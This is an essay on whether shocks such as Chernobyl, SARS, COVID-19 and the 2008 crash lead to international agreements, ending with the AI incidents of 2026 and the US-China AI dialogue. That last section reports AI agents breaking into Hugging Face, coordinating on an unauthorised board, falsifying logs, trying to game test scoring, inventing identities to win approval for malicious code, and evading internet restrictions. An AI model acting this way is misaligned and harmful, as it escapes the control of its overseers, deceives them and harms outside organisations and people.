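In December 2017 the Basel Committee finished the remaining parts of its programme. They limit how far banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own risk models, and change how banks calculate the capital they need for trading. Members were supposed to apply them from 2022, but in early 2020 the Committee allowed another year because of the pandemic.

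The US plan of July 2023 would have raised capital requirements for large banks by about 20 percent, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). The Mondaq law-firm briefing *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026) notes that the plan went well beyond the Basel text and attributes its failure to opposition from Congress, the banking industry and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors.

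Regulators published a replacement in March 2026. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026) puts the estimated cut in required common equity at 4.8 percent for the largest banks, 5.2 percent for regional banks and 7.8 percent for community banks. These are percentages of the existing requirement, so a 4.8 percent cut would lower the invented bank's requirement from 49 to about 46.6. Schroeder's *Bowman: Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote that month.

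The European Union has applied everything except the trading rules since January 2025. It postponed those by two years, and in June 2026 the European Commission adopted a softer version to run from 2027 to the end of 2029, unless the European Parliament or the member states objected. The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* describes a "multiplier" that would offset the extra capital some banks would otherwise need. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* reports that the Commission first wanted to see what the United States and Britain would do. The Commission was also preparing permanent changes, and *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that in early December it was likely to drop a rebate from the standard method of calculation.

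Britain plans to apply most of the rules in January 2027 and those on trading models a year later. Sam Woods, who heads the Prudential Regulation Authority, called the trading-model rules the "very last piece" of the programme agreed after the crisis. He said in *PRA sets out adjustments to its market risk internal model approach* that Britain had taken extra time to see how other countries were applying them.

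The Bank of England has separately proposed lower requirements for large lenders that work mainly in Britain. It estimates that its wider reforms could free £175 billion for lending, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026). It argues that more capital makes crises rarer but loans more expensive, so it judges common equity of about 11 percent to be right for the system as a whole. That is still far above the Basel minimum, so some of the loosening may be a reasonable adjustment after years of experience with the rules.

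### Memory, lobbying and elections

If fading memory explained the loosening, rules would loosen gradually and tighten again after a new scare. The record partly fits this. Congress did not relax the American law until 2018, and regulators proposed stricter rules within five months of the bank failures of March 2023. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) notes that the proposal would have applied the new method to every bank with at least $100 billion in assets. But the scare did not last long enough for the proposal to be adopted.

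Lobbying explains why that proposal met such resistance. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the banks persuaded Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press the Federal Reserve to reconsider, which delayed the process until Donald Trump was back in office. But banks had also fought Basel III fiercely in 2010, and governments adopted it anyway. Lobbying alone therefore can't explain why banks won after 2023. Public anger at the banks was much greater in 2010, so memory of the crisis probably determined how much their lobbying could achieve.

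Neither explanation accounts for the speed of the latest change. American regulators went from a proposed rise of about 20 percent to a proposed cut of 4.8 percent in under three years, and memories of 2008 can't have faded that much in that time. But the people in office did change. Michael Barr, who had led the 2023 plan, stepped down as vice chair for supervision in early 2025, and Bowman succeeded him. Trump has appointed four of the Federal Reserve's seven governors. Barr stayed on as a governor and opposed the new proposal, warning that it would increase risks in the financial system.

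In Europe the most visible cause is competition. A European government can remember the crisis and still decide that its banks shouldn't face stricter rules than American ones. The Basel standards carry no penalty for a country that falls behind, so when the United States delayed, other countries had good reason to wait. This is roughly what Downs and colleagues would predict for a fairly deep agreement without enforcement.

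Some lessons have lasted. The 2026 American proposal would make regional banks count paper losses on some of their bonds, phased in over five years. But it would not cover bonds that a bank plans to hold to maturity, where Silicon Valley Bank had most of its losses. Bowman also wants to raise the size thresholds in bank rules in line with inflation and growth, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). That change is harder to classify, because it would formally loosen the rules, but leaving the thresholds fixed would tighten them as banks grow.

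How directly the banks shaped the 2026 proposal is disputed. The campaign group Better Markets has sued, accusing Bowman of secret meetings with the heads of Wall Street banks. In November, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (Perera, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve had asked the judge to dismiss the case as premature because the rules were not final.

Banks seem to worry more about the next election than about the public's memory of 2008. Some large banks have pressed Bowman for deeper cuts, but six industry executives told Asharq Al-Awsat that banks hoped she would win votes from governors appointed by Democrats, because a change backed by both parties would be harder to undo.

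## How often shocks fail to produce agreement

Chernobyl, the Cuban Missile Crisis and the crash of 2008 are the usual examples of shocks that brought governments together, because an agreement followed each one. Shocks that lead to no agreement are seldom cited as precedents, so the famous cases can show how an agreement follows a shock but not how often this happens.

Looking only at successes can also mislead about what helps. Suppose that 100 shocks led to 10 treaties, and that negotiators already had a draft in 8 of the 10 cases. Whether this suggests that drafts help depends on the 90 failures. If negotiators had a draft in 72 of those, then 8 of the 80 shocks with a draft led to a treaty, as did 2 of the 20 without one. Both rates are 10 percent, so the draft made no difference. If they had a draft in only 12 of the failures, the rates are 40 percent with a draft and 2.5 percent without.

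Nobody has a complete list of shocks, so researchers have studied every disaster of a certain kind, whether or not it led to agreement, or every policy change in a set of organisations, whether or not a shock preceded it.

### Disasters in 85 countries

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined whether exposure to disasters was associated with policy change in 85 countries. These countries reported under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 UN plan for reducing the harm from floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards. Governments graded their own progress on 22 tasks from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). The researchers measured policy change as each country's average grade for 2011–2015 minus its average for 2007–2011.

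They then compared this with the disasters each country had suffered in 2007–2011, using the number of events, deaths and people affected, as well as economic losses. They measured each figure against the country's own history, so a score above 1 means a worse period than usual. If disasters prompt reform, countries with high scores should have improved more.

About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters than usual tended to report slightly less of it, though the correlations were very weak. The result held for rich and poor countries, for different kinds of hazard and for historical baselines of 10 to 40 years.

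Countries varied widely around the average. Chile's economic losses were about 5.5 times its long-run average, and its grade rose by 0.85, the second-largest improvement. Japan's losses were 3.4 times its average in a period that included the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima accident, but its grade did not change.

Nohrstedt and colleagues point out some of the study's weaknesses themselves. Governments graded their own progress, and no outsider checked the grades. A country that suffered a disaster in 2007 and reformed by 2009 would already have had a higher grade in the first period, which would make its later improvement look smaller. The researchers found that a country's starting grade made no significant difference, so this probably did not drive the result. A country could also get a high disaster score from events that went unnoticed abroad. Australia scored 2.94 for deaths after storms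 and floods killed 21 people.

The study covers national policy and leaves out cooperation between neighbours, such as the warning system that Indian Ocean countries built after the 2004 tsunami, so it gives no success rate for treaties. But even in national policy, where a government can improve its own flood defences without other countries' consent, a bad run of disasters did not reliably lead to action. Governments that need each other's consent are unlikely to do better.

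Repetition may matter more than severity. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that one-off events tend not to open a policy window, and that windows open as experience of a problem accumulates. Neighbours' experience may also matter.

### Bursts without an obvious shock

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated equilibrium theory in the 1990s to explain how long periods of stability in American policy give way to sudden large changes. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in international politics. *Policy punctuations in global governance*, by Lundgren, Sommerer and Tallberg, examines changes in the policy output of five international organisations between 1980 and 2015.

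They used kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most changes are tiny and a few are enormous. For a set of changes $x$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$\frac{E[(x-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}.$$

The bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If an organisation's output moved up or down by 1 in eighteen years out of twenty, up by 10 in one year and down by 10 in another, its kurtosis would be about 8.4. All five organisations had high kurtosis, so their policies changed in bursts.

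The statistic cannot show what set off the bursts. If an organisation changes its rules only once pressure for change passes some threshold, steady pressure will produce years without change followed by a burst, without any disaster. Lundgren and colleagues studied how institutional features affect the pattern, and their result is compatible with shocks causing all the bursts or none of them.

### SARS and a revision already under way

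Individual cases can show more about how shocks lead to agreement, and two respiratory diseases from China are useful to compare. SARS spread to more than two dozen countries in early 2003 and killed almost 800 people before health authorities contained it that July. Chinese officials had played down the outbreak for months. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, had little power to make them report it, because the binding International Health Regulations then required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

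WHO's members asked for a revision of the International Health Regulations in 1995, but it was still unfinished eight years later. After SARS, they completed it in about two years, and the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, adopted the new regulations in May 2005. Governments must now tell WHO within 24 hours of assessing any event that might become an international emergency, whatever the disease, and WHO may act on reports from other sources.

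This was easier than writing a treaty for two reasons. It dealt with warning, as the notification convention of 1986 did, and giving a warning requires little of a government. The regulations also bind every WHO member that does not reject them in time, so the revision took effect in June 2007 without parliaments having to ratify it. Governments that ignore the regulations face no penalty.

The regulations had some effect when the next coronavirus appeared. On 1 January 2020 WHO asked China to verify reports of pneumonia in Wuhan, and Chinese officials replied two days later. The regulations had less influence on what governments did next, and many closed their borders against WHO's advice.

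The 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa came between the two. The Option Space notes that critics blamed WHO for declaring an emergency very late and that experts called for better coordination, but no new binding agreement followed.

### COVID-19 and the treaty nobody can sign

COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts and closed much of the world economy, but it did not produce the fastest and deepest agreement. This suggests that the size of a shock does not by itself determine the response.

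WHO's members decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement in December 2021, almost two years after the first reports from Wuhan. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) counts 13 formal rounds of talks before negotiators finished a text on 16 April 2025. Slovakia then insisted on a committee vote. According to Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement* (2025), 124 states voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained, including Russia, Italy and Iran. WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) records that the full Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day, 20 May.

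That was 1,967 days after the first reports. The Chernobyl conventions had needed 153.

Adoption also left the most contentious part unsettled, because the negotiators had postponed an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". According to PAHO (2025), WHO's regional office for the Americas, countries can sign the agreement only after the Assembly adopts this annex, and it will enter into force after 60 ratifications. The negotiators missed the May 2026 date for the Assembly to consider the annex, and the new target is May 2027.

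Governments agree in outline that countries that find a dangerous pathogen should quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return get a fair share of the vaccines, tests and drugs. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), whose headline wrongly says the treaty is signed, reports that wealthy countries have agreed that 20 percent of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency would go to WHO. Governments disagree about when a company takes on its share of the duty.

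Many lower-income countries want companies to register and sign a contract with WHO before they see the data. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a "federated model" proposed by African countries. Samples and data would stay under national or regional control, and a manufacturer would need both an access agreement with the country or region and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

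Wealthy countries reply that such conditions would slow research when speed matters most. In January 2020 Chinese scientists put the virus's genome in a public database, and vaccine developers started work almost at once. James Love, who directs the nonprofit Knowledge Ecology International, suggests leaving the data open and making companies accept the duty by contract before they sell their products in a country. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports the lower-income countries, thinks this gives away those countries' bargaining power. She told NPR that a company that already has its vaccine "can just say no".

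Her objection has force, because a country's leverage is greatest before it hands over the data, and in 2021 rich countries bought enough vaccine to cover their populations several times over while poorer ones waited. But a company that dislikes the conditions may also find the sequence elsewhere. Pakistan's delegate argued in November 2026 that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share faster if they can see what they will get in return.

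The pandemic made an agreement urgent but also deepened the quarrel over who should pay for it. A partial model already existed. Since 2011, WHO has run an influenza scheme under which countries share virus samples and manufacturers promise vaccines or other help in return. Extending that scheme to all pathogens with pandemic potential has proved much harder than copying the nuclear guidelines was in 1986.

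Urgency had faded by autumn 2026. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for the Third World Network after the September round, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports "significant progress" on both access and benefits in the November round, with three more rounds planned between January and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms the aim of finishing by May. If the negotiators succeed, governments will be able to sign the agreement more than seven years after the outbreak.

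A less ambitious reform moved faster. In June 2024 the Assembly amended the health regulations again, adding a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency". The amendments took effect in September 2025 under the same opt-out rule.

### The American exit and the quarrel over origins

The United States will not sign the agreement. In May 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr told the Assembly by video that the agreement would "lock in all of the dysfunction" of WHO's pandemic response, as UN Geneva (2025) reported. On 22 January 2026 the United States announced that it had completed its withdrawal from WHO. HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) gives as the first reason the organisation's mishandling of a pandemic "that arose out of Wuhan, China". WHO disputes that the exit is complete because the United States still owes it $278 million, according to CIDRAP's *US formally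 withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*.

The American withdrawal also deprives WHO of dues that had covered about a fifth of its operating budget. The United States is now signing its own deals with individual countries, some of which exchange pathogen data for health aid. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute fears that these deals could undermine the common system before it is set up. A country that already has an American deal has less reason to hold out for a good annex.

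The dispute over where the virus came from began in the first months of the pandemic. Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, and within weeks China imposed duties of about 80 percent on Australian barley, which Beijing said was purely a trade matter. In a March 2021 joint study, WHO and Chinese scientists judged a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but WHO's director-general said the question needed more work. That July China rejected a second phase that would have included audits of Wuhan laboratories. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured a natural spillover from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the data the group had requested.

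The Option Space contrasts the uncertainty about the virus's origin with Chernobyl, where the radioactive trail led clearly to one reactor, and describes that uncertainty as a notable barrier to cooperation. It probably was a barrier in Washington, where the origins dispute fed hostility to WHO. It explains much less of the disagreement over the annex, which divides rich countries from poor ones and would be just as hard to settle if everyone agreed on where the virus came from.

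### The Depression, when fear drove states apart

The slump that followed the Wall Street crash of 1929 made international cooperation worse. In March 1930 a League of Nations conference produced a convention to hold tariffs steady, but too few states ratified it and it never took effect. That June the United States raised its tariffs sharply with the Smoot–Hawley Act, and several trading partners retaliated. When Austria's largest bank failed in May 1931, France made its help conditional on Austria giving up a planned customs union with Germany. Britain left the gold standard that September and adopted a general tariff the following year.

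The value of world trade had fallen by about two-thirds by June 1933, when delegates from more than 60 countries met in London to stabilise currencies and revive trade. Three weeks later President Roosevelt rejected even a temporary currency deal because he thought it would hinder his effort to raise American prices. The conference ended in July without any important agreement.

The inequality that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom used for tariff treaties suggests one reason. If the punishment for cheating lasts forever, the benefits that a cheat loses add up to

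$$\frac{B\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

With $\delta$, the weight on the next period, at 0.95, this total is 19 times the benefit of a single period. A government that expects to lose office or run out of gold within months cares less about the future. If its $\delta$ drops to 0.8, the total is only 4 times the benefit, and a much smaller temptation is enough to break the deal. The slump also increased the temptation, since a tariff offered the prospect of immediate jobs at home.

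Governments disagreed about the cause of the Depression. France and its allies wanted sound money and a return to gold, while Washington wanted higher prices. Many economic historians now think that leaving gold helped countries recover, so an agreement on French terms might have done more harm than having no agreement. The United States, Britain and France reached a loose understanding on currencies in 1936, seven years after the crash.

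### Two shipwrecks and a hole in the ozone layer

Treaties followed two disasters at sea, although no agreement had been prepared before either one. The *Titanic* sank in April 1912, killing about 1,500 people. It had lifeboat seats for only about half the people aboard, which British rules allowed. Governments met in London in November 1913 and signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea in January 1914. The convention required lifeboat places for everyone on board and a continuous radio watch on many ships, and it shared the cost of a patrol to look for icebergs in the North Atlantic. War broke out before it took effect, but many countries applied parts of it anyway. A replacement signed in 1929 took effect in 1933.

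In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran onto a reef off Cornwall and spilled about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil, which reached the beaches of England and Brittany. The ship flew the Liberian flag and lay outside British waters. The British government had no clear legal authority when it bombed the wreck to burn the oil, and it was unclear who would pay for the damage. The UN's shipping agency set up a legal committee within months, and two conventions followed in November 1969. One allowed coastal states to act against a stricken ship on the high seas. The other made shipowners liable for oil damage up to a limit and required insurance. Both entered into force in 1975.

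The ozone hole was a scientific finding rather than an accident. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention in Vienna that set no limits on the gases. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 committed its parties to halving their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

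The Option Space treats the ozone hole as the shock that made action possible, and credits much of the success to groundwork by the UN's environment programme and to DuPont, the leading CFC producer, which had reason to expect profits from substitutes. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down the hole's influence on the talks, because scientists could not explain it at the time. DuPont supported international limits from 1986 but did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, after the treaty was signed. The treaty's design also mattered, because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out and let the parties tighten its limits as the science improved. The parties have since phased out about 98 percent of the substances it covers.

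### Eight shocks compared

The table measures time from the event or its discovery, or from the first public reports for COVID-19. The entries on drafts, causes and depth are judgements on which others might reasonably differ.

| Shock | Months to signature | Months to entry into force | Draft beforehand | Harm across borders | Agreed cause | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*, 1912 | 21 | Never; successor after 21 years | No | Yes, passengers of many nations | Yes | Medium |
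| *Torrey Canyon*, 1967 | 32 | 98 | No | Yes | Yes | Medium |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | 28 | 43 | Yes | Yes | Not fully | High, and later higher |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 5 | 6 | Yes, as guidelines | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Cuban crisis, 1962 | 8 | 8, on signature | Yes, inside larger plans | Threatened | On slow messages | Low |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | 24, to agreement | 52, to first phase | Yes, an older standard | Yes | Mostly | Fairly high |
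| SARS, 2003 | 26, to adoption | 51 | Yes, unfinished | Yes | Yes | Low to medium |
| COVID-19, 2019 | 65, to adoption; not yet open for signature | Not in force | Only for influenza | Yes | Origin disputed | Undecided |

The Option Space proposes five conditions that make an agreement after a warning shot more likely: an institution able to convene states, clear attribution, harm across borders, political alignment and a solution ready to use. It describes them as a rough map rather than a predictive model, and notes that they overlap.

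An existing institution clearly helped in 1986, but states agreed on the *Titanic* convention without a standing maritime organisation, and in less time than they took to revise the health regulations. WHO has long experience and almost every state as a member, yet the pandemic annex remains unfinished. The tariff talks of 1930 failed even though the League of Nations hosted them.

The evidence is mixed on whether knowing the cause of a shock helps produce agreement. The causes were clear in most of the cases that ended in a treaty, but governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Scientists did have a well-supported theory of how CFCs destroy ozone. It may be enough for governments to agree on what to restrict, even if they can't yet explain the event that alarmed them.

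In every case in the table, harm crossed borders or threatened to, so the table cannot show whether cross-border harm is necessary for agreement. The best evidence is the accident at Three Mile Island, which is not in the table; it harmed no other country and led to no treaty. Shared harm does not guarantee cooperation, since the Depression harmed almost everyone and still set states against each other.

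Political alignment may be the most important condition, but it is the hardest to use because observers tend to infer it from whether governments reached agreement. Before 1987, few people would have expected the Reagan administration, which disliked regulation, to champion the ozone treaty. Unless observers can identify alignment in advance, using it to explain agreement is circular.

Of the factors in the table, a ready solution best fits the timings. The five cases with a draft took 5, 8, 24, 26 and 28 months, and the three without one took 21, 32 and 65. The difference is in the expected direction, but the evidence is weak. Of the 56 ways to pick three cases out of eight, 7 give a group that ranks at least as slow overall as these three, so a pattern this strong would appear by chance about one time in eight even if drafts made no difference. Counting COVID-19 as a case with a draft,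 because the influenza scheme was a sort of draft, raises that probability to 12 in 28.

The two fastest agreements were also among the shallowest, so low depth explains their speed about as well as drafts do. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so eight cases are too few to separate their effects. Three of the eight (Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19) are also main cases in the essay that proposed the conditions, so they are not an independent test. The table also has the same selection problem, because it includes only cases in which governments at least began to negotiate.

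### Causing an agreement or hastening it

Governments had started work on many of the agreements credited to shocks before the shocks occurred. The revision of the International Health Regulations had been under way for eight years when SARS appeared, the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer came before news of the ozone hole, and both superpowers had included a direct communications link in their disarmament plans before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Governments also reach agreements without a disaster. They signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, before anyone had fought over Antarctica or put weapons into orbit.

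Whether a shock caused an agreement or only brought it forward depends on how long governments would otherwise have taken. Suppose a stalled text has a 5 percent chance of adoption in any ordinary year. The chance that it is still stalled after ten years is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent. A shock that gets it signed within months has therefore probably brought adoption forward by at least a decade, and calling the shock a mere accelerator understates its effect. If the yearly chance was 50 percent, the text would almost certainly have passed within ten years, and the shock moved the date by perhaps a year or two. Nobody can observe this yearly chance, but a long deadlock suggests that it was low. By that standard, SARS did more for the health regulations than the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole did for the ozone talks, which were already moving.

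Shocks seem to have the clearest causal role when they introduce a new subject for negotiation. Before the *Torrey Canyon* ran aground, governments had rules against deliberately dumping oil but were not negotiating over who should pay for a wreck. The pandemic came close to introducing a new subject too, the exchange of pathogen data for vaccines. Biodiversity treaties already applied benefit-sharing to genetic resources in general, but WHO's scheme covered only influenza viruses. These are also the slow cases in the table, because negotiators had to work out both the principle and the text after the event.

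A shock can also postpone agreement on other issues. The pandemic delayed the UN climate summit planned for 2020 by a year and the five-yearly review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by more than two. Studies that cover only what followed in the same field would leave out these delays.

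## What the AI incidents of 2026 led to

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for other developers. An agent is a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little step-by-step instruction. Ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the United States and China announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. The timing suggests that the attack prompted the agreement, as scares have prompted others between rivals, but the two governments had already agreed in May to hold talks on AI. When their presidents met in November, it was still unclear how the channel would operate.

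### The incidents

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July and began during a test of AI agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that the agents falsified logs to hide what they were doing.

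Other cases came out over the following weeks. On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that another case emerged in August, in which an Anthropic model in a British security test had invented identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. The Australian government also disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access in June to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

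Together these cases fit the definition of a warning shot, since agents did things their makers had not intended and people could still stop them. They fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event less well, because the public did not learn of everything at once. It learned of the attack in July, of its cause some days later and of the Australian breach after that. But a run of similar events can hold attention longer than one event, as the air crashes of 1978 and 1979 did.

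### Pauses, an essay and a voluntary accord

The companies acted before any government did. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. These pauses were short, and OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

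A longer interruption followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. The company then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

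On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to ChinaTechNews, Amodei argued that stricter regulation would require cooperation between the United States and China, but also that China must not become the dominant AI power.

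Both governments at first saw such warnings as a trick to help the other side. Trump dismissed the fear of AI as a "sick conspiracy" meant to give China an advantage, and Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to give America one. In the signing model, this kind of distrust lowers the value of an agreement because each government suspects that the proposed remedy is meant to harm it.

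On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Public support for AI rules was already high before the incidents. In 2025 Gallup found that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. The Pew Research Center found the same year that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Pollsters would need to ask the same questions again after July to show whether the incidents raised these figures. But support for rules had little room to rise, and it had not produced an international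 agreement in 2025. If the incidents changed opinion, the most important change was probably in how urgent people thought the issue was.

### Talks that began before the attack

American and Chinese officials had discussed the dangers of AI two years earlier, with no incident to prompt them. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that government experts should meet, and they met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive". The newsletter aisafetychina credits that meeting with leading to the agreement on keeping human control over nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi announced in Lima in November 2024. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years.

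Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 ended the freeze. On 19 May, almost two months before the attack on Hugging Face, China's foreign ministry said that the two presidents had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in trade talks with China, called the planned discussion of "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements.

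On 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the two governments use their talks for a modest exchange of technical practices on subjects such as cybersecurity and the misuse of AI to make weapons. They also recommended leaving export controls out of the talks and sending delegations that paired senior officials with technical experts, noting that the Geneva meeting had stalled. That same month, Edelman, a speaker in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), said the dialogue between the two countries rested on mutual interest, not mutual trust.

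The governments agreed on the dialogue in May, before the incidents, so the incidents cannot have caused it, though they may well have led to the proposed incident alert channel. The May announcement mentioned only talks. The first public American proposal for an alert system came on 20 September, when Bessent put it to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). By then the attack and METR's account of it had been public for weeks. However, Bessent's "AI protocols" could have included a warning system from the start, in which case the attack only made it more urgent.

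### What the two governments wrote in September

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet on the results late on the last night, and Beijing published its own account the next day. The two governments did not sign a joint document on AI. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American text, and ChinaTechNews quotes the AI passages from both.

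| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

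The biggest difference is over what to call the technology. Trump had decided that "artificial intelligence" was a poor name, and he wrote after the talks that Xi seemed to like his replacement, "superintelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to the American position and "respects" the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference may not matter now, because the White House uses the new term for the whole technology. It could matter if officials ever write a definition. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a definition that followed their usage might not cover an incident like July's.

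Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the dialogue is part of the trade talks led by Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, and that the two men had already held a first session. This gives the dialogue senior leaders who meet often, but it also means a dispute over tariffs or trade could interrupt it.

Neither text defines an incident or specifies what the governments must tell each other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out the same day in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The 1963 hotline memorandum was much more specific. The two governments went slightly further for their armed forces in September, when they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The same Associated Press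 report noted that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

Separating the channel from harder subjects made it easier to agree on, as it had in 1963. Stanciuc reports that the Americans kept export controls on chips out of the September talks. The channel therefore requires both governments to give up almost nothing, so its adoption is weak evidence of how frightened either was.

### The Shenzhen meeting

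Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Earlier that month, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, which quotes him, predicted that the two presidents would bring the hotline closer to completion.

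The meeting between Xi and Trump produced little in writing on AI. China's official account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and that Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. The presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not for AI specifically. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account describes no specific safety mechanism.

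The next day Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xi's words in the Chinese account cover AI in general and do not mention the armed forces.

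TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must do to be "involved". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research group, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

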